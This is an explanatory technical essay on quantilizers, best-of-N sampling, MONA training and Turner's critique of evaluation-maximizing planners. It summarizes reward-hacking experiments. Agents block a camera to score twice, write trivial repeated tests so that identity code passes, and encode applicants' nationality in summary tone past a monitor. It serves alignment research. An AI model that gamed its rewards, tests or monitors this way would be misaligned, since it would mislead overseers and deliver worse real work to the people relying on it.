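A quantilizer's guarantee comes from choosing at random among many options, so that no single hidden cost can affect all of its choices. A planner doesn't get the same protection by adding a bonus for ordinary behavior to the score and then picking the single option with the highest total. As Carey points out, that option may still have a tiny base probability and therefore a huge density ratio.

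The optimality result also depends on which hidden effects are possible. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) shows that if hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, either maximizing or imitating has a better guarantee than any quantilizer in between. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. Every departure from the base distribution makes some options less likely, and those options could have large hidden benefits that had offset equally large harms from other options. Carey considers unlimited losses and benefits the realistic assumption for a fully general, autonomous system, whose actions can have complex effects far into the future.

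### The same limit in best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling obeys a similar bound. Its density ratio never exceeds N, so its expected harm is at most N times that of an ordinary answer. Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 have the same limit, but the quantilizer's choice outranks 95% of ordinary answers on average, compared with 91% for best-of-10. Best-of-10 has a 35% chance of returning an answer from outside the top tenth. Best-of-N needs N = 19 to match the quantilizer's average rank, which nearly doubles the limit on expected harm.

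Drawing more answers also raises the limit in best-of-N. It doesn't in Sriraman and Block's variant, which returns a random answer from the top N/M. They derive this variant by maximizing the average predicted reward minus a penalty on density ratios above M. The penalty's weight is the largest possible reward, so no gain in score can make up for exceeding M. They prove that the solution is the base distribution restricted to the top 1/M of answers by score, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, although they don't cite Taylor.

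With a finite number of draws, the variant only approximates this distribution, but the limit on harm still holds exactly because each of the N answers has at most an M/N chance of being returned. Carey mentions that Mishra and colleagues also rediscovered the idea in 2017 and used it for planning in a learned world model.

### Repeated choices

If a robot quantilizes each choice separately, the probability of harm over a whole task can rise by more than a factor of 1/q. Five choices at q = 0.1 can raise it by a factor of up to 10⁵, so a one-in-a-million harm could reach 10%. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that quantilizers handle poorly.

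Suppose couriers leave 6.3% of parcels beside a fire exit. One parcel there does no harm, but five in a row block the door. Couriers block it in about one in a million sets of five deliveries, since 0.063⁵ is about 0.000001. If the reward model scores that spot highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 leaves a parcel there 63% of the time, so it blocks the door in about 10% of sets of five, even though no single delivery looks unusual.

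The factors multiply like this only when the harm depends on a combination of choices. If each of the five choices has its own one-in-a-million risk, quantilizing raises the total risk from about 5 in a million to at most 50 in a million.

The robot can restore the original bound by quantilizing whole plans. It draws complete five-delivery plans from the base distribution, ranks them by total score and picks at random from the top tenth. The chance of a blocked door is then at most one in 100,000. But each step gets much less optimization. A factor of ten spread over five steps averages only 1.58 per step, equivalent to choosing from the top 63% each time. Over 100 steps, the same factor is equivalent to choosing from the top 98% each time, which is hardly different from imitation.

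If the score for each delivery is spread evenly from 0 to 1, ordinary couriers average 2.5 points over five deliveries. Quantilizing whole plans raises this to about 3.6, and quantilizing each delivery separately raises it to 4.75. Quantilizing whole plans also requires a base distribution over complete tasks, which takes far more data to learn than one over single choices.

When the total harm is the sum of separate harms in the states the robot visits, one compromise is to limit how much more often the robot visits each state than the couriers do. The 1/q bound still holds, by the same proof with visit counts in place of probabilities. This approach would cover the fire exit only if the state description included how many parcels are already there.

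### Tests with corrupted rewards and human demonstrations

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper's quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. The base distribution is therefore uniform over states, and a reward threshold replaces the top fraction.

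A quantilizer's average true reward has a proven lower bound in environments where good states are common and the agent can stay in any state it likes. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, an observed-reward threshold of 0.968 leaves at least 3.2% of states to choose from, so the agent has at most a 3.2% chance of picking a corrupt one. Its average true reward is then at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94 out of 1. Under similar assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose nearly all of the available true reward. So can a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward, because it can't tell which states are corrupt.

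They also ran a test on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, one to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the other tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method, and its softmax version chooses actions at random, favoring those with higher estimated values. The last row shows what an agent would earn by picking one of the goal tiles or the corrupt tile with equal probability and staying there.

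| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Equal chance for each tile (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The quantilizing agents did much better than the others, especially with several goal tiles. But all three thresholds should give the same result, because no tile has a reward between 0.1 and 0.9. With one goal tile, the results for thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 are far below the calculated 0.45, so the agent in the experiment apparently favored the corrupt tile, which an agent that followed the definition would not do.

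Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation as high as 0.45, because an agent that settles on the corrupt tile earns almost nothing from then on. An operator who deploys only one robot could therefore still get a poor result despite the better average.

The softmax agent's poor results show that randomness alone isn't enough. If many actions lead to the corrupt state and only one leads to a good state, an agent that randomizes over actions will usually end up in the corrupt state. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies can also fail, because many of them may collect their reward in the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose sampling among policies that earn their rewards in separate sets of states, but they consider this version impractical because of the data and computation it needs.

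Carey tested quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations in three simulated environments, each with a flawed reward:

- In Mountain Car, the agent should drive to the finish line quickly, but the flawed reward measures how far to the right the car is.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should move forward without falling, but the flawed reward measures how far it leans forward.
- In Video Pinball, the flawed reward is the game score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true reward subtracts a penalty for this trick.

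Carey ranked the demonstrations by the flawed reward and trained a network to imitate the top fraction q, with q between 0.01 and 0.5. In all three environments, the quantilizers earned more true reward than agents trained to maximize the flawed reward. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments.

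These results are the opposite of what the theory suggests, because Video Pinball was the only environment where the quantilizer had a guarantee. In Hopper, the demonstrations that leaned further forward also tended to be better, so choosing them helped even without a guarantee. Limited data may have hurt the quantilizers in Video Pinball, where Carey had only 380 demonstrations, compared with 3,835 for Hopper, so the top 1% contained about four games. The trained networks are also only approximate quantilizers, and the 1/q bound doesn't cover their errors.

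### What limited optimization costs

Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, argues that quantilizing sacrifices too much safety for the optimization it provides. Each halving of the set of options counts as one bit of optimization, so q = 0.1 provides 3.3 bits and q = 0.001 provides 10, while the possible increase in harm rises from tenfold to a thousandfold. If quality follows a normal distribution and the scores are accurate, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the top thousandth 3.37, so the gain less than doubles while the potential harm grows a hundredfold.

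Jermyn expects developers to get more from larger models trained for longer. They could also have a generative model imitate more capable agents, but those agents' ordinary actions may be riskier, and some of the agents may be misaligned. Google DeepMind judged in 2025 that limiting optimization reduces performance too much.

This loss is smaller when the reward model is flawed, because some of the optimization given up would have exploited the model's errors. In the earlier example with one overrated answer in a thousand, choosing at random from the top 5% earned more true reward than best-of-N did at any N. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning the race, so a quantilizer could give up that 20% and choose among many winning strategies.

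Quantilizers can be implemented for single answers without much difficulty. Sriraman and Block's procedure is about as simple as best-of-N, although the wiki entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

The case for quantilizing is strongest when a rare mistake would be extremely costly. Suppose an ordinary decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 billion accident, for an expected cost of $10,000. With q = 0.1, the expected cost could rise to $100,000. Even in that worst case, quantilizing is worthwhile if it gains more than $90,000 per decision over ordinary behavior. A maximizer might cause the accident every time, so in its worst case it would have to gain nearly $10 billion per decision to be worthwhile.

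Carey's *When to use quantilization* gives conditions for a task to suit quantilization. Doing moderately better than a human demonstrator must be enough, and the score must rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation. Everything important must appear in either the score or the demonstrations. The system must also not make very large, unrecognized benefits of human behavior rarer. Carey leaves open whether any important real tasks meet these conditions, and considers this mainly a question for experiments.

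## Proposals that change what is optimized instead of how hard

A quantilizer keeps the learned score but limits how strongly the planner selects by it. Two other proposals change what is optimized. MONA stops rewarding an agent for the later effects of its actions, and Alex Turner argues for agents that don't aim at high evaluations.

### Training on one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method for agents whose overseers can't recognize every bad strategy. It targets multi-step reward hacks, in which the agent must combine at least two steps to earn the undeserved reward.

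Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by its own reward plus everything the agent earns afterwards. MONA judges it by

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what happens next. The training procedure hardly changes:

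1. The agent attempts the task as usual.
2. The developers cut each recorded attempt into single steps and treat every step as a complete episode.
3. They add the approval to each step's reward.
4. A standard algorithm updates the policy on these one-step episodes, so no later reward flows back to an earlier action.

One of the test environments, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. Suppose the intended route takes six steps and the trick takes 20. With 1 point per box and a penalty of 0.01 per step, the intended route scores 0.94 and the trick scores 1.80, so ordinary reinforcement learning favors the trick.

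Now suppose the approval is the value of the next state to someone who intends to push in only one box. A step toward the hole leaves five steps to go and scores −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94, while a detour toward the camera leaves seven and scores −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92. Neither score includes the point for the second box, so the agent has no reason to prepare for it.

### What happened in the three environments

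*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes. The MONA agent never did this, and it behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes. In a separate test, Farquhar and colleagues started from a policy that always used the trick, and training with MONA eliminated the behavior, so the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

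The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem, then wrote code, which earned reward for passing those tests. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not coverage. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it otherwise had little left to learn, and they suspect that this instruction affected training in subtle ways.

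In the loan task, the model summarized an application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is about what MONA scored. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher by describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. A monitor that penalized any hint of nationality almost never applied the penalty. When the researchers swapped only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's score collapsed, while the MONA agent's stayed the same.

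Both agents received the same feedback in the two language tasks, so the difference came from whether the second step's reward could influence the first step. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but the researchers designed the tasks to contain a multi-step hack.

### Approval from predictions, not outcomes

Whether approval prevents hacking depends on where it comes from. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the resulting reward as approval. The hacking came back, with the agent learning to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries because the frozen model reacted to tone.

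They therefore want the overseer to predict an action's usefulness instead of observing it. In the safest version, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. Usually they would settle for a prediction of how useful the action is to the agent. At the other extreme, if the overseer plays out the whole episode and rewards the first action for the result, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning again. Expert predictors can fail too, because traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and so raise the approval for the behavior the overseer wanted to prevent.

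The drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when developers could still mostly detect and patch reward hacks.

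An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the trained policy does at least as well as an expert from every state if the approval for each action is the exact value of letting the expert take over after it. They don't prove that the policy never hacks. MONA removes the incentive to set up a hack, but an agent could still set one up by accident or pursue one because of goals it acquired elsewhere.

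### One-step approval in a deployed planner

MONA is a training method, and the policy it produces chooses actions without search. But a planner could use the same objective. At each step, it would score every candidate action by immediate reward plus learned approval and execute the one with the highest score.

Some of the protection would carry over. Suppose the parcel robot could cover the camera that rates its deliveries and then drop parcels anywhere. A planner that adds up predicted ratings over a whole trip credits the first move with all the later ratings. A one-step planner credits that move only with its own approval, which should be low if the approval model assigns little value to covering a camera. This reason for planning only a short way ahead is separate from the safe horizon, which limits the damage from wrong dynamics. In Camera Dropbox, the agent hacked with a long horizon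 even though it planned with the exact rules of the grid.

The theorem about experts carries over in a weaker form. Suppose the planner's score for every action is within ε of the true value of taking that action and then handing over to the expert. By the argument for uniform error bounds in the first section, each choice is at most 2ε worse than the expert's own. Added up over the discounted future, the planner's value is at least

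V(expert) − 2ε/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 points on a scale where returns can reach 100. At ε = 0.5, the bound is 100 points, so it rules nothing out. The bound holds however many actions the planner compares, but only if ε limits the error for every action in every state, a condition that learned models rarely meet.

Without it, the one-step planner has the same problem as step-by-step search with a learned verifier, where every step is another chance to choose an overrated option. Looking only one step ahead doesn't help, because the error is in how that step is rated. *MONA three month later updates*, a follow-up by the same group, describes fully myopic training as roughly the usual practice of rating single chatbot responses, and Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization on such responses.

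Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering the user or writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns memorized outputs, and that it leaves the agent an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. They propose keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate. The blog post *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback* addresses the concern that training would produce actions that merely look good to the judges. It argues that fooling a person about one step is harder than fooling them about the result of a task that took weeks.

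That answer is reasonable during training, when a human overseer can spend days on a rating or hire a research team. But a planner that compares thousands of actions per second needs a learned approval model, and nobody reviews the chosen action before the robot executes it.

Heath tested learned approval, though still only for training. Two classifiers estimated the probabilities of intended and of hacked behavior, and approval was the first probability minus the second. The best run had no hacking, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Most configurations also had only one run. The absence of hacking is therefore very weak evidence that learned approval resists exploitation, and the experiment did not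 test search at deployment.

### The planner as an adversary

Beren Millidge argues in *AGI will have learnt utility functions* that an agent planning in the real world must use a learned reward model, because it has to score futures that haven't happened and nobody can write down a correct rule for scoring all of them. The planner then "effectively acts as an adversary to the reward model", because it pushes toward unfamiliar futures where the model wrongly predicts a high reward.

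Millidge draws the partly hopeful conclusion that a planner strong enough to exploit its reward model would act on noise in that model, and so behave incoherently instead of pursuing some alien goal. The quality of the reward model would therefore limit how much optimization the agent could usefully apply. A commenter objected that an agent can pursue a broken goal coherently.

The commenter has the stronger argument, at least for systematic errors like the glass doors, which the robot would drive at every time. Poor results limit how much search is useful, but nothing in the planner stops it at that limit, because its own scores keep rising.

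### Turner's case against maximizing evaluations

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in several essays in 2022 that designers should avoid this contest. He objects to any agent whose main aim is to find the plan that some evaluator rates highest, whether the evaluator is a network, a simulated committee or a mathematical function, and even if the agent never physically tampers with it. He does not object to using an evaluator to give rewards in training, so his argument applies to a deployed planner that maximizes approval but not to MONA's training procedure. Turner expects few problems when there are a handful of possible actions, but serious ones once an action can be three paragraphs of text.

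He illustrates the point with a mother who makes one child care about whatever she would evaluate as hard work, and makes the other care about working hard. At first the children behave alike. Then the first child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that she unconsciously rates plans higher if they involve the teacher. A much smarter version of this child might find a meaningless string of symbols that makes his model of his mother output a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The second child has no reason to write down such a string, because doing so isn't hard work.

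Simpler goals don't help, because an evaluator for "make diamonds" also has to score correctly every plan the agent can imagine. Turner estimated about a 95% chance that developers will fail to train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent planner, and about a 90% chance if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the planner.

Turner's alternative treats values as learned influences on decisions, which he calls shards. They affect which plans the agent thinks of, which it develops further, and what it thinks about next. In his sketch of a planning program, an agent that values diamonds starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, accepts the first that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. The agent can still make mistakes, but Turner argues that it won't search for plans that fool it, because an agent that can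 think about its own thinking would predict that such a search yields few diamonds.

The sketch alone gives little protection, because the agent accepts an overrated change like any other improvement. Over 1,000 proposals, the agent has a 63% chance of encountering an overrated change if such changes are as common as the glass-door routes, but only a 0.1% chance if they are one in a million. Turner's argument therefore depends on the process that generates proposals and on the agent's ability to recognize and avoid a dangerous search.

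### The replies

Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote "MONA", objected that Turner's own program looks like an evaluation-maximizer, since it generates changes to a plan and keeps those that raise a score. Shah asked for a definition that covers the proposals Turner rejects, excludes Turner's alternative, and shows why only the rejected proposals lead to disaster. Turner made several attempts but thought none was sufficient, and said he was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction.

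Turner argued that the plans an agent proposes depend on what its training rewarded. An agent rewarded for high ratings will have learned tricks for getting them, so it will readily think of studying how the evaluator works, while an agent rewarded for diamonds will have learned about diamonds. Shah accepted much of this but replied that the argument was now about training histories, and that Turner had not shown how to produce the good one. Training might instead produce a child who values difficult work, takes harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Shah also thought that both kinds of agent rely on some learned model to notice when a plan is deceptive.

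Other critics based their argument on how strong agents work. A typical design has a network that proposes actions, a world model that predicts their results, a value network that rates those results, and a tree search that returns the action with the highest expected rating. Together, these parts search for the value network's mistakes, even if no one intended it. One critic imagined "liemonds", fakes that are much easier to make than diamonds and that the value network can't distinguish from them. Training would correct the errors that the agent found during training, but a new environment would contain others that a capable planner would find.

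A defender of Turner's view conceded that this design optimizes its value function, but argued that a different agent might ask its planner for diamonds instead of a high rating. That agent would study how diamonds form and visit jewelers, and nothing in that process would lead it to liemonds. Turner likewise accepts that an exhaustive search over plans would exploit its evaluator, but denies that capable agents have to work that way. One objection is that a smarter agent considers more options, which brings the problem back. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds would not want to become smarter in a way that deludes it. He anticipated the further objection that this leaves the agent to solve the alignment problem for its own successors.

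### Evidence that would separate the two views

The disagreement is partly testable. Researchers could train one plan generator on an evaluator's scores and another on real outcomes, then have the same imperfect evaluator score plans from both. Turner's view implies that the second generator would propose far fewer overrated plans, and that this advantage would survive as the agent becomes more capable and easy ways to fake good results become available. His critics expect the advantage to shrink as the search improves. Researchers would have to hold the strength of selection constant, because a weaker search exploits fewer of the evaluator's errors regardless of what the generator was trained on. They could also tell an agent about a flaw in its own evaluator and see whether it avoids plans that exploit the flaw, even with no penalty for exploiting it.

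Some 2026 experiments with world models are relevant to the generator's role. Sommer and Schilling's planner RP1 began to rely on imaginary grasps, as Turner would predict for a generator that learns from predicted scores, and it stopped when they retrained it. Jia and colleagues' success with averaged recordings also suggests that the source of the plans matters a great deal. But RP1 improved because Sommer and Schilling corrected the world model as well as retraining the generator, and a critic would also expect that improvement.

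Turner's answer to the critics depends on the agent deciding for itself which plans to search for, and neither experiment tested such an agent. Without that test, his view supports training plan generators on real outcomes, but it doesn't justify letting a planner search harder against a learned score.
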